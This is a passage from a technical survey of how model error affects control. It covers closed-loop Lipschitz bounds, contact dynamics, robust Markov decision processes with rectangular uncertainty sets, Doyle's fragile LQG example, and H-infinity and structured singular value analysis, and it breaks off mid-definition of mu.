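The n-step bound assumes that the simulator and the plant receive the same fixed actions. A policy that observes the state will choose different actions once the two runs differ, so the bound should use the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, meaning the plant and its controller together.

If a plant multiplies its displacement by 1.05 at each step, a controller that pushes back by 0.15 of the displacement lowers the Lipschitz constant from 1.05 to 0.9. An error of 1 mm per step then adds up to at most 1 cm, compared with 2.6 m after 100 steps without feedback. A controller that pushed equally hard in the wrong direction would raise the constant to 1.2.

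Fan and Ramadge prove a return bound for deterministic dynamics with a closed-loop constant η in place of K. The bound uses the average one-step error on the data instead of the largest error anywhere. For a deterministic policy, η is the sensitivity of the next state to the current state, plus its sensitivity to the action times the policy's sensitivity to the state. Because this sum ignores signs, it gives 1.05 + 0.15 = 1.2 for the stabilising controller too. The bound still holds, but it doesn't reflect the controller's stabilising effect. To get the 0.9, the designer has to analyse the combined dynamics directly, as control engineers do.

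They also argue that γη < 1 holds if the controller samples fast enough. In their example, where the state is a position and a velocity and the action is an acceleration, η approaches 1 as the time step shrinks. The argument requires γ to stay fixed, which makes the horizon shorter in seconds as the time step shrinks. If the horizon is fixed at two seconds instead, γ also approaches 1, and the limit of about 65 per cent growth a second still applies.

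The suboptimality of the simulator's best policy is still at most the sum of two performance gaps, its own and that of the plant's best policy. Each gap now has its own closed-loop constant, and the plant's best policy is unknown. Stabilising one controller therefore bounds only one of the gaps.

The Lipschitz constant K also depends on how the designer measures distance. A robot's state mixes metres, radians and metres per second, and there is no natural way to convert between them. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, study a system in which x₁ becomes 0.9x₁ + x₂ and x₂ becomes 0.9x₂. All disturbances eventually die away, but because x₂ feeds into x₁, one step can first increase the distance between two states by 53 per cent, so K is 1.53. If both variables are in millimetres and the simulator errs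 by up to 1 mm a step, the bound on the error after 100 steps is more than half a light-year. Weighting x₂ twenty times as heavily as x₁ lowers K to 0.93 and gives a bound of 27 cm on the error in x₁, compared with a true worst case of about 10 cm.

### Shorter runs and longer predictions

A designer who learns the simulator from data can keep K small during training. Asadi and colleagues did this by limiting the weights of a neural network. They then trained controllers in the learned simulator and tested them on the original tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. Intermediate limits gave the best controllers. Luo and colleagues explain the trade-off by noting that a simulator with a very small K cannot imitate a plant whose own constant is large, so the one-step error rises.

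Another option, as in the previous section, is to keep the simulated runs short. Fan and Ramadge analyse branched rollouts, which start from states recorded on the plant and continue in the simulator for a few steps. They represent the shorter length by a smaller discount factor β, and the condition becomes βη < 1. With β = 0.9, or about ten steps, η can be as high as 1.11. Even with a perfect simulator, the short runs visit a different mix of states, which adds at most 10 out of 100 to the bound for γ = 0.99.

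Multi-step models avoid feeding predictions back into the simulator. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) train a separate predictor for each number of steps ahead, giving each one the true initial state and the whole sequence of actions. For eight steps, this cuts the larger of the two terms in their bound from 28 times a constant to 7 times that constant. In three simulated control tasks, controllers trained with multi-step models matched or beat those trained with one-step models on average over 100 runs.

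Somalwar and colleagues show that, for linear systems whose full state is measured, a one-step model uses data most efficiently and direct multi-step prediction least efficiently. The order reverses if the model treats a partial, noisy measurement as the full state. In one such system, only the multi-step predictor led to a controller that stabilised the plant. A simulator that omits delayed commands has a similar fault, so multi-step prediction may help there too. However, it needs more data. *Least-Squares Multi-Step Koopman Operator Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that each recorded run supplies only one training example. Multi-step prediction does not help an ordinary physics simulator, which advances one step at a time.

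### Contact, impact and friction

All the bounds above need a finite K, but physical contact often rules this out. *A Modular Residual Learning Framework to Enhance Model-Based Approach for Robust Locomotion* (2025) describes a legged robot as a hybrid system whose state changes smoothly between contacts and jumps at each one.

Suppose a foot moving down at 1 metre per second stops instantly when it hits the floor, but the simulator places it 1 mm too high. The simulated foot lands a millisecond late, and during that millisecond the two velocities differ by 1 metre per second. A height error of one micrometre would produce the same velocity difference for a shorter time, so no finite Lipschitz constant K holds across the impact. The difference disappears once both the real and simulated feet are on the floor, but the worst-case constant doesn't account for this, so the bound is far too pessimistic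 here.

Other contacts separate the two runs permanently. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) describes two blocks that touch the ground at one corner in almost the same position. One block's centre of mass is just left of the corner and the other's is just right of it, so the blocks soon end up in very different states. Friction can cause a similar split. When static friction exceeds sliding friction, a joint stays still until the force on it passes a threshold and then suddenly accelerates, so a tiny error in the force can determine whether the joint moves.

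Random jitter can make the average outcome smooth even when individual outcomes are not. If the block's position varies by about 1 mm between trials, a simulator error of 0.1 mm changes the probability of toppling left by at most four percentage points.

Many simulators avoid discontinuities by making contact soft. When Parmar and colleagues dropped a 100 mm cube in the simulator MuJoCo, with a stiffness close to the default, it sank 12 mm into the ground. Real hard objects often deform too little to see. Softness lowers the simulator's K, and the designer can use the smaller of the two constants in the n-step bound. But it also raises Δ, because the simulated cube moves into a floor that stops the real one. Stiff contact also makes it harder to learn a simulator from data. In Parmar and colleagues' tests, the stiffest contact made learning about 100 times less data-efficient for long-term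 prediction, partly because neural networks tend to fit smooth functions.

Some researchers therefore learn smooth quantities and derive the jumps from them. *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) learns the distance between two bodies, which changes smoothly even when the contact force does not. With 60 seconds of real data, the model predicted realistic impacts and sticking. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) gives its predictor information about contact, and reports that one-step predictors without this information drift significantly.

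*CHyLL* (2025) changes the geometry of the state space. It "glues" the state just before an impact to the state just after, treating them as one point, which makes the motion continuous. It identifies these pairs by unusually large stretching in the data. On four benchmark systems, it had the lowest long-horizon prediction error of the methods compared. In the landing-foot example, gluing would remove the one-millisecond discrepancy. It would not help with the block on its corner, where the two outcomes really are different. To bound the return, the reward would also have to vary smoothly in the new geometry, and a penalty on foot speed would not, because the speed jumps at the glued point.

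*Learning Economic Model Predictive Control via Clustering and Kernel-Based Lipschitz Regression* (2025) instead uses a learned predictor that is smooth within each cluster of data but can jump between clusters. Each cluster has its own Lipschitz constant, calculated from the predictor's derivatives. These constants limit error growth only while the simulated and real runs are in the same cluster. The method also assumes that the real system is Lipschitz, which is false for a system with impacts.

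### Estimating the constant

Measurements alone can give a lower bound on K but not an upper bound. Any two recorded transitions with the same action give a stretching factor, and K is at least the largest factor found, but an untested pair may have a larger one. *BoBDeLaN* (2026), which learns models of robot dynamics, notes of its own estimates that the largest sensitivity over a sample is not an upper bound over the whole domain.

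If the simulator is a neural network with common activation functions, K is at most the product of the norms of its weight matrices, as the review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains. This bound can be much larger than K, because the layers rarely all stretch the same change in input by their maximum amounts.

The effect of overestimating the constant depends on how the designer uses it. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Neural Optimal Control* (2026) computes controllers from recorded data and an assumed limit on the plant's sensitivity. Doubling that limit raised the controller's average cost by 4 to 34 per cent, depending on the data, and quadrupling it raised the cost by 10 to 61 per cent. An underestimate would have invalidated the guarantee. The n-step bound is much more sensitive to overestimates because it raises K to high powers. Over 100 steps, estimating K as 1.05 when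 it is 1 makes the bound 26 times larger.

The designer needs a Lipschitz constant for the plant to bound Δ from tests, even though the n-step bound can use the simulator's constant. Δ is the largest error at any state and action, and tests cover only some of them. To bound the error between two test points, the designer has to assume a limit on how quickly the plant's response changes from one to the other, and that limit is a Lipschitz constant of the plant.

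## Planning for the worst model in a set: robust Markov decision processes

The bounds so far limit the loss of a policy that the designer chose as if the simulator were exact. A robust Markov decision process brings the model error into the choice itself. The designer specifies an uncertainty set U of transition probabilities and looks for the policy that solves

max over policies π of [ min over models P′ in U of J(π, P′) ].

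If the plant is in U, its return J(π, P) is one of the values over which the minimum is taken, so the minimum is a lower bound on real performance. The argument requires no smoothness assumption or Lipschitz constant. The bound also holds for a policy chosen by optimisation, because containment makes the bounds for all policies valid simultaneously. It therefore avoids the optimistic bias described in the first section, which Ou and Bi (2024) discuss as the "optimizer's curse" in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*.

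The robust calculation gives each policy its own floor, whereas the simulation lemma allows the same loss for all of them. In the earlier example, with γ = 0.99 and an L1 error of 0.02, the lemma allowed any policy to lose up to 49.7 out of 100. The exact formula limited the loss to about 5 for a policy that usually recovers from a stumble, but using it required the policy's visits or values on the plant. In the robust calculation, an opponent picks the worst model within that L1 distance of the simulator. The resulting limit is also about 5 if the policy's worst-case values differ by at most 5 between any two states, and computing it requires only the simulator and the set.

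If the designer builds U from data by a method that gives a set containing the plant 95 per cent of the time, the floor holds at least 95 per cent of the time. Grand-Clément sets the short proof as an exercise. A later section covers whether anyone can build such a set for a real robot.

### Where the theory came from

Satia and Lave published the first paper on robust Markov decision processes in 1973. They let the probabilities for each state and action vary separately, and noted the similarity to Shapley's stochastic games of 1953, in which two opponents jointly control a random system. Most work over the next three decades described the uncertainty with linear constraints, such as an interval for each probability, and solved linear programs at every iteration. According to Ou and Bi, these methods were slow, and their policies were too cautious because linear constraints can describe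 statistical uncertainty badly.

The modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui extended value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, to the worst case. They also introduced sets defined by statistical distances such as KL divergence. They assumed that the set was rectangular, meaning that the worst case at one state does not restrict the worst case at another. They called this assumption essential but did not prove that it was. Bagnell and colleagues had shown in 2001 that the general problem is computationally hard. In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem gave a different proof and showed that a weaker form of rectangularity is enough for efficient planning.

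### Two forms of rectangularity

In an (s,a)-rectangular set, each state-action pair has its own set of possible next-state distributions. The imagined opponent, called the adversary, picks one distribution from each set, and every combination of picks is a model in U. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state, but the distributions for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is therefore also s-rectangular.

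The toy robot from the first section shows the difference. Its long stride lands well with probability p and its short stride with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.2 and 0.7. Because both strides depend on the same p, the set is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular. Tossing a coin to choose each stride guarantees a return of 2.4. If the designer enlarges the set to make it (s,a)-rectangular, the adversary can use p = 0.2 for the long stride and p = 0.7 for the short one. The coin toss then guarantees only 1.2, and the best policy is to take the short stride every time, which guarantees 1.4.

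Ou and Bi describe the two forms in terms of what the adversary knows when it chooses the probabilities. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, it effectively sees the robot's action first, whereas with an s-rectangular set it must choose before seeing the action.

If a single unknown friction coefficient affects more than one state, the resulting set of models has neither form. If friction is high when the left knee bends, it is also high when the right knee bends. A rectangular set covering the same range lets the adversary choose a different coefficient in every state, so it includes many physically impossible models. The floor remains valid but may be lower than necessary, as a later section discusses.

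### One worst-case backup

A backup updates the value of one state from the values of its possible successors. Suppose an action leads to next states with values 10, 5 and 0, and the nominal probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected next value is 7.5. With an L1 radius of 0.2, the absolute changes in the probabilities can sum to at most 0.2. The adversary lowers the expected value most by moving 0.1 of the probability from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the expected value drops to 6.5. With an immediate reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the action's value falls from 7.75 to 6.85.

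This can change the decision. Suppose another action has the same immediate reward and leads, in the simulator, to a state worth 7.4 with certainty. An ordinary planner prefers the first action, since 7.5 is more than 7.4. Within the same L1 radius, the adversary can move 0.1 of the second action's probability to the state worth 0, which reduces its value to 6.66. This is still more than the first action's 6.5, so the robust planner picks the second action.

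The table compares five common sets in this example, where p is a candidate distribution and p̂ is the nominal one. Wasserstein distance also requires a distance between states, so suppose the three states are the knee being on target, 1° short and 10° short.

| Set | What the radius limits | Radius | Worst probabilities | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | the change in each probability | 0.1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 6.50 |
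| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 0.2 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 6.50 |
| Kullback–Leibler | Σ p ln(p/p̂) | 0.05 | 0.46, 0.36, 0.18 | 6.39 |
| Chi-square | Σ (p − p̂)²/p̂ | 0.1 | 0.46, 0.37, 0.17 | 6.44 |
| Wasserstein | average distance moved | 0.2° | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 6.50 |

I chose the radii to make the losses similar, but the adversary causes them differently in each set. In the interval and L1 sets, it moves probability from the best state to the worst, however far apart they are. In the Wasserstein set, the designer loses 5 per degree when the adversary moves the knee from on target to 1° short, but only 1 per degree when it moves the knee all the way to 10° short. The adversary therefore uses its whole budget on small errors. For a small chi-square radius ρ, the worst expected value is the nominal mean minus √(ρ × variance), so the penalty is largest for actions with the most variable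 outcomes.

The choice of set matters most when the simulator is deterministic. KL and chi-square sets, measured from the plant to the simulator as here, exclude any transition that has zero probability in the simulator. If the simulator is deterministic, they therefore contain only the simulator itself, whatever the radius, and offer no protection. An L1 set is too permissive, because the adversary can move some of the probability to any state, including one with the robot on its back. A Wasserstein set allows large jumps only with small probability, so it comes closer to the errors that a slightly wrong friction coefficient causes.

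With thousands of next states, finding the worst distribution looks like a large optimisation problem, but it often reduces to a search over one number. Chen and colleagues give such a formula for total variation. If the radius is σ, half the L1 radius, the worst expected value is

max over α of { Σ p̂(s′) min(V(s′), α) − σ(α − min V) },

where α caps the next-state values and ranges from the lowest to the highest of them. In the example the best cap is 10, and the formula gives 7.5 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.5 again.

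### The robust Bellman operator

Putting the worst-case backup into the Bellman equation gives the robust Bellman operator. For an (s,a)-rectangular set with a separate set U(s,a) for each state and action, it turns a list of values V into a new list TV:

(TV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

For an s-rectangular set, the maximum runs over probability distributions on the actions, and the adversary picks the next-state distributions for all the actions together.

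The operator T is a contraction, which means that applying it to two lists of values reduces the largest difference between them to at most γ times its original size. Suppose V and W differ by at most d in every state. Their averages under any one distribution then also differ by at most d. The distribution that is worst for W therefore gives V an average at most d above W's minimum, and V's own minimum can be no higher than that. The same argument with V and W swapped shows that the two minima differ by at most d. Choosing the best action cannot increase this difference, and discounting reduces it to at most γd. Exactly one list of values, V*, therefore satisfies V* = TV*.

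The contraction holds for any closed set, rectangular or not, but rectangularity is needed to show that V* is the robust return. For a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the actions are the available next-state distributions and the rewards are the designer's with the sign reversed. Solving it gives a worst distribution for each state. If the set is rectangular, these distributions combine into a single model in U, and the policy's values in that model are the calculated ones. Without rectangularity, the combination may lie outside U. The calculated values are still a lower bound, but possibly no model in U attains them.

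Robust value iteration starts from any list of values and applies T repeatedly. If γ = 0.99 and the initial error is at most 100, about 920 rounds reduce it to 0.01. Grand-Clément gives a test for the error that doesn't require knowing V*. The error is at most ε once another round changes no value by more than ε(1−γ). The designer then takes the actions that attain the maximum in each state. The resulting policy's worst-case return is within 2εγ/(1−γ) of the best possible, which is about 2 out of 100 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01.

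To certify a particular policy, the designer runs the same iteration with the policy held fixed. If the rewards are never negative and the iteration starts from zero, the values rise towards the policy's worst-case return, so stopping early still gives a valid lower bound on that return.

### When the best policy tosses a coin

With a closed (s,a)-rectangular set, some optimal robust policy needs neither memory nor randomness. The adversary's choice for one action does not affect its choices for the others, so each action in a state has a fixed worst-case value, and the designer can pick the action with the highest value. Choosing among actions at random only averages their values, which cannot exceed the highest one.

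With an s-rectangular set, randomising can help because a model that is bad for one action may be good for another. If the set is also convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its models, some robust policy still needs no memory, but it may have to randomise. Grand-Clément shows that if d independent numbers describe the uncertainty in a state, the policy needs to mix at most d + 1 actions there. The toy robot has one unknown number, p, and mixes two strides.

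For these sets, the designer can guarantee the same value by choosing the policy before seeing the adversary's model as by choosing it afterwards. U therefore contains a single worst model for which the robust policy is also an ordinary optimal policy. For the toy robot, this model has p = 0.5, where each of the two strides earns 2.4 and so does the coin toss.

Planning for this pessimistic model as usual works only if the planner breaks ties correctly. At p = 0.5, an ordinary planner could equally well return "always take the long stride", whose floor over the full range of p is 0.9.

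### Plants that change during operation

So far the adversary has chosen one model and kept to it. A real plant can change: motors heat up, batteries run down and floors get wet. For closed (s,a)-rectangular sets and closed convex s-rectangular sets, the best guaranteed return is the same even if the adversary can pick a new model at every step. (In the s-rectangular case, it must still choose before seeing the action.)

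Switching models over time gains the adversary nothing, because a robust policy against a fixed adversary can ignore the past. Against such a policy, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a best policy that does not change over time. The designer therefore gets protection against a drifting plant without giving up any of the guaranteed return, provided the plant stays in the set throughout.

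This result also shows when rectangularity is a realistic assumption. Grand-Clément proves that if the adversary can change the model at each step after seeing the state, any set becomes equivalent to the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. A rectangular set is justified for a friction coefficient that can vary freely from one step to the next, but not for an unknown coefficient that stays constant.

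### What fails without rectangularity

For general uncertainty sets, a robust policy may need memory. Grand-Clément illustrates this with a version of the toy robot in which p is either 0 or 1 and never changes. The best policy without memory chooses every stride by coin toss and guarantees a return of 2.4. A policy with memory needs only one coin toss, because the outcome of the first stride reveals which stride always works. This raises the guaranteed return to 4.3.

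This set is s-rectangular but not convex. If p could take any value between 0 and 1, the adversary would choose 0.5, the first landing would reveal nothing useful, and the guarantee would return to 2.4. Wiesemann and colleagues proved that memory can also be necessary when the set is not rectangular. For example, if states share a friction coefficient, a slip in one state is evidence about all the others. A later section discusses the value of learning from such evidence.

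The best policy can also depend on where the system starts. Suppose a single unknown p between 0 and 1 affects two states, A and B, and only the first step counts. State A gives a reward of 1 − p. In state B, the designer can play safe for a reward of 0 or gamble for an expected reward of 2p − 1. If the system always starts in B, the designer should play safe, because the gamble's expected reward is −1 in the worst case, p = 0. If the system starts in A or B with equal probability, playing safe guarantees only 0, because A's reward is also 0 when p = 1. Gambling half the time in B instead earns an average of 1/4 whatever p is, because the gamble's expected reward rises as A's reward falls. No policy is best for both starting conditions, but with a closed, convex s-rectangular set, one policy is best for every starting distribution.

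Even calculating the floor of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and colleagues that uses the Hamiltonian-cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network of one-way roads between n towns allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

The proof turns the map into a robust Markov decision process. Each town is a state with only one action, so the designer has nothing to decide. The system starts in the home town. Each visit there gives a reward of 1, and visits to other towns give none. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road and tries to delay every return home. As an extra constraint, the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, just as those of the roads out do. This links the states, so the set is not rectangular.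 Without this constraint, the adversary could send the traveller into a loop that never returns home.

With the constraint, the average time between visits home is at most n steps. The discounted return is therefore at least 1/(1−γⁿ), and it equals this only if every trip home takes exactly n steps. The adversary can arrange this if and only if the map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. An algorithm that could decide whether the worst-case return was as low as 1/(1−γⁿ) would therefore solve the Hamiltonian-cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

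This leaves little room for a more general class of sets that is equally easy to solve. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that only the two rectangular forms allow a Bellman-type solution for every reward function. Some other sets allow one if the reward does not depend on the next state, but Grand-Clément and colleagues show that a rectangular set then gives the same worst-case returns. The hardness result concerns the worst instances, so approximate methods may still work well on particular non-rectangular problems.

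### Current algorithms

For (s,a)-rectangular sets, each backup splits into a separate small problem for each action, and fast methods have existed since 2005. Backups for s-rectangular sets are harder because the designer's mixture of actions and the adversary's choice depend on each other. Wiesemann and colleagues solved each backup with general-purpose optimisation software, which limited them to small problems.

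*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives much faster methods for sets in which the adversary has a fixed budget to divide among the actions in each state. The methods cover budgets measured by L1 distance, Euclidean distance and divergences such as KL. They start with a trial value for the state and compute, for each action separately, the smallest change in its transition probabilities that lowers its value to the trial value. If the total change is within the budget, the adversary can force the state's value at least that low, and the next trial value should be lower. Otherwise it should be higher. Ho and colleagues report that the methods run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning.

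Ho and colleagues also survey the alternatives. Policy iteration alternates between calculating the current policy's worst-case values and improving the policy. Each evaluation requires solving the adversary's whole decision process, so some versions stop the evaluation early. A method by Derman and colleagues replaces the adversary with penalty terms and runs almost as fast as ordinary planning. But its worst-case "probabilities" may be negative or fail to add up to 1, which can make the policy too cautious. Policy-gradient methods improve the policy in small steps, using the worst-case model for the current policy to find the direction. Researchers have also written the problem as a single convex program, but so far its coefficients are exponentially large, which makes it impractical.

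Most of these algorithms work through a finite list of states, which suits several applications that Ho and colleagues mention, such as medical decisions and production planning. A legged robot has too many states for this approach. Bolt, the two-legged robot from the first section, has six joints, and dividing each joint's angle and speed into only ten levels gives 10¹² states, before counting the tilt of the body. Roboticists therefore approximate the worst case by training neural networks against an adversary, which a later section covers. The exact guarantees above do not automatically apply to such approximations.

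### How many samples a robust policy needs

A simulator is often a program that returns a random next state without revealing the probabilities. The learner then has to estimate the nominal model before planning. Chen and colleagues analyse a method that draws N next states from the nominal model for each state and action, uses the observed frequencies as the centre of the uncertainty set, and runs robust value iteration. For an (s,a)-rectangular set with total variation radius σ, the worst-case return is within ε of the best possible, with high probability, once N is of the order of

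1 / ((1−γ)² · max(1−γ, σ) · ε²),

ignoring logarithmic factors and provided that ε is not too large. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do substantially better.

If the radius σ is no larger than 1−γ, robust planning needs the same 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples as ordinary planning. With a larger radius, it needs fewer. For example, with γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it needs about a tenth as many.

Fewer samples are needed because the adversary shortens the effective horizon. At every step it can send at least σ of the probability to the worst state, wherever the robot is. The worst-case values of any two states therefore differ by at most 1/(1−γ(1−σ)), which is about 9 here instead of 100, and smaller differences are easier to estimate. The factor 1−σ acts as a second discount, as it did in the tight version of the simulation lemma. The drawback is that the policy plans for a world in which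 the robot can be sent to the worst state about once every ten steps, or five times a second at 50 decisions a second. The reduction in samples also depends on the distance used, and Chen and colleagues note that chi-square sets have markedly different sample requirements.

All these samples come from the nominal model, not the plant. The learner can use them to estimate the centre of the set, but the designer has to supply the radius. With unlimited simulator data, the learner could compute the robust policy almost perfectly, but the policy's return on the plant could still fall below the calculated floor if the plant lay outside the set.

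## Guaranteeing stability for every plant in a set: H-infinity control and the structured singular value

In 1978 John Doyle showed that a controller that is optimal for its nominal model can become unstable on a plant that differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount. His example used LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control, which assumes a linear plant, Gaussian noise, and a cost that is quadratic in the state and the control action. An LQG controller measures only part of the state and estimates the rest with a Kalman filter, which combines the model's predictions with noisy measurements. It then acts on the estimate as if it were the true state. If the model is exact, no other policy has a lower expected cost.

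As an earlier section explained, the loss from using a wrong model of a linear system with quadratic costs is proportional to the square of the model error when that error is small enough. Doyle's example shows that the error may have to be very small for this to hold.

### An optimal controller with almost no margin

The plant has two states, x₁ and x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w, with measurement y = x₁ + v.

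Here u is the control action, w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and v is measurement noise of intensity 1. The objective is to minimise the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The input gain m could be the torque a motor produces per unit of current. The nominal model has m = 1, and the Kalman filter uses that value.

The optimal action is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, where f = 2 + √(4+q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the error in its prediction of y, where d = 2 + √(4+σ). Together, the two states and their two estimates form a linear system of order four. It can be stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive, because the roots of that polynomial determine whether deviations grow or die away. The constant coefficient is

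1 + (1 − m)df,

so stability requires m < 1 + 1/(df).

With q = σ = 1, the limit is about 1.056, so a motor six per cent stronger than the model assumes makes the loop unstable. With q = σ = 10,000, the limit is about 1.0001. Even in the most favourable case, with q and σ close to zero, the limit is only 1.0625.

If the controller can measure both states, the characteristic polynomial becomes s² + (mf − 2)s + 1, and the loop is stable for every m above 2/f. Since f is at least 4, the loop stays stable when the input gain is halved or increased by any amount. Every continuous-time controller of this full-state type has the same guarantee and also tolerates a phase lag of up to 60 degrees. Raising q widens the margin when the controller measures the full state but narrows it when the controller has to estimate the state.

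The plant is not especially hard to control. If the designer instead assumes a very strong disturbance that enters only through the same channel as the control input, the LQG controller nearly recovers the full-state margins. The fragility therefore depends on an assumption about noise that a designer might never question. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) points out that for some other plants no controller is robust.

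Lee and colleagues also show that fragile problems can require far more data. They study a discrete-time version of Doyle's example in which the learner must estimate the input gain from recorded runs. A single parameter, also called σ, sets both the measurement noise and the penalty on control. As σ approaches zero, the loss caused by a given error in the estimate grows as σ^(−3/2), while each run supplies a roughly constant amount of information. If σ is reduced a hundredfold, the learner therefore needs about a thousand times as many runs to keep the same expected loss. The bound applies to any method that turns recorded data into a fixed linear controller, once the data set is large enough.

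### The H-infinity norm and the small-gain condition

Doyle's example led engineers to design for a whole set of plants, so they needed a measure of model error that applies to dynamic systems. If the input to a stable linear system is a sine wave, the output settles to a sine wave of the same frequency with a different amplitude and phase. The H-infinity norm of a system G, written ‖G‖∞, is its largest amplification at any frequency. If the system has several inputs and outputs, the norm is the largest amplification over all frequencies and all combinations of inputs. It also equals the largest possible ratio of output size to input size for any input of finite energy, where a signal's size is the square root of its total energy.

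The analysis splits the feedback loop into a known part and an uncertain part. The known part, M, is the stable system formed by the nominal model and the controller. The uncertain part, Δ, is the model error, another stable system that takes an output of M and feeds its own output back into M. The small-gain theorem states that if ‖M‖∞ < 1, the loop is stable for every such Δ with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose a disturbance of size e enters the loop. Each trip around the loop multiplies its size by at most ρ = ‖M‖∞‖Δ‖∞, which is less than 1. The total is at most e(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = e/(1 − ρ), so a bounded disturbance has a bounded effect. This half of the argument doesn't need Δ to be linear or constant over time.

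The condition is also necessary. If M amplifies some sine wave by a factor of 1 or more, a Δ of norm at most 1 can return the wave to M with the amplitude and phase needed to sustain it forever. In *Robust Control*, Wu constructs such a Δ from the singular value decomposition of M at that frequency. Unlike the bounds from one-step error, the condition contains no horizon or discount factor.

A scalar example from Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, shows how this works with an error that depends on frequency. The plant is P̂(1 + W₁Δ), where P̂ is the nominal model, Δ has norm at most 1, and the weight W₁ sets the largest relative error at each frequency. They use

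W₁(s) = (s + 1) / (20(0.01s + 1)), evaluated at s = jω for frequency ω.

This allows an error of 5 per cent for slow signals, about 100 per cent at 20 radians per second and up to 500 per cent for very fast ones. Models are typically good at low frequencies and poor at high ones.

Dahleh and colleagues choose a controller K for which P̂K = 20/(s + 1). The nominal loop's response from command to output is then T = 20/(s + 21). M equals W₁T apart from its sign, so the small-gain condition is |W₁T| < 1 at every frequency. The largest value of |W₁T| is 0.83, near 46 radians per second, so K stabilizes every plant in the set, and would still do so if the errors were 1.2 times larger.

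The set includes plants with an unmodelled delay. A delay of τ seconds produces a relative error of 2|sin(ωτ/2)|, which never exceeds |W₁| for a delay of 50 milliseconds. The certificate therefore covers a 50-millisecond delay, or 60 with the spare factor of 1.2, although the nominal model has no state for delayed commands. If a delay were the only error, the exact limit would be 81 milliseconds. The certified limit is lower because the set also contains plants that are harder to stabilise than a pure delay.

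### H-infinity control as a game

In H-infinity control, the designer chooses the controller that minimises the largest amplification from disturbances to errors. This is a game against an opponent who chooses the disturbance, much like the game against nature in a robust Markov decision process.

Suppose the state changes according to xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ. The designer picks u to keep the sum of x² + u² small. The opponent picks w to make it large but pays γ²w² for each disturbance. If the value of the game from state x is px², then

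px² = min over u of max over w of [ x² + u² − γ²w² + p(x + u + w)² ].

This has the form of the robust Bellman equation, with costs instead of rewards and no discount. If the opponent cannot get a positive total payoff starting from x = 0, the total of x² + u² never exceeds γ² times the total of w², so the amplification is at most γ.

When γ is infinite, the opponent's best choice is no disturbance, and the designer uses the ordinary optimal controller, u = −0.618x, which has a worst amplification of 1.90. With γ = 2 the designer corrects more strongly, with u = −0.758x. As γ falls towards √2, the controller approaches u = −x, which has a worst amplification of 1.41. Below √2 the opponent's payoff is unbounded under any controller, so no controller has a smaller worst amplification. When disturbances are random rather than chosen by an opponent, the average cost of u = −x is 24 per cent higher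 than that of the ordinary controller.

In a robust Markov decision process, the adversary usually has a separate limit at every step. H-infinity control instead penalizes the total energy of the disturbance, so the adversary can do nothing for a while and then apply a large disturbance. By the small-gain theorem, a controller that keeps the amplification from disturbances to error signals below γ also keeps the system stable when the model error is any stable system of norm up to 1/γ that maps the error signals back to disturbances.

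In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) use an inequality version of this equation for nonlinear plants. They look for a non-negative function V of the state that increases by at most γ²|d|² − |e|² at each step, where d is the disturbance and e the error. If such a V exists, the amplification is at most γ, even if neither V nor the controller is optimal.

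### Why the structure of the error matters

The small-gain condition is exact if Δ can be any system of a given size, but real errors usually have structure. One motor may be too strong and another too weak, but commands to one still don't affect the other. If the designer ignores this structure, the certificate has to cover plants that can't exist. Rectangular uncertainty sets cause the same problem when one friction coefficient affects many states.

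NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025) illustrates this with a plant that has two inputs and two outputs. Each output integrates its own input, and the first output also integrates ten times the second input. The controller feeds each output back to its own input with a gain of 1. If the relative error at the inputs is an arbitrary two-by-two system, the largest amplification of M is 5.09, so the loop is certain to be stable only for errors smaller than 1/5.09 = 0.196. But if each input has its own separate error, the loop is stable for any errors smaller than 1, which is about five times the limit found by ignoring this structure.

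The difference comes from crosstalk. If a fifth of the first command leaks into the second input with its sign reversed, the loop oscillates indefinitely at 1 radian per second. The smaller figure applies if such a leak is physically possible, which NASA leaves to the engineer to determine.

The structured singular value, μ, measures robustness to errors with a given structure. At each frequency, Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it as

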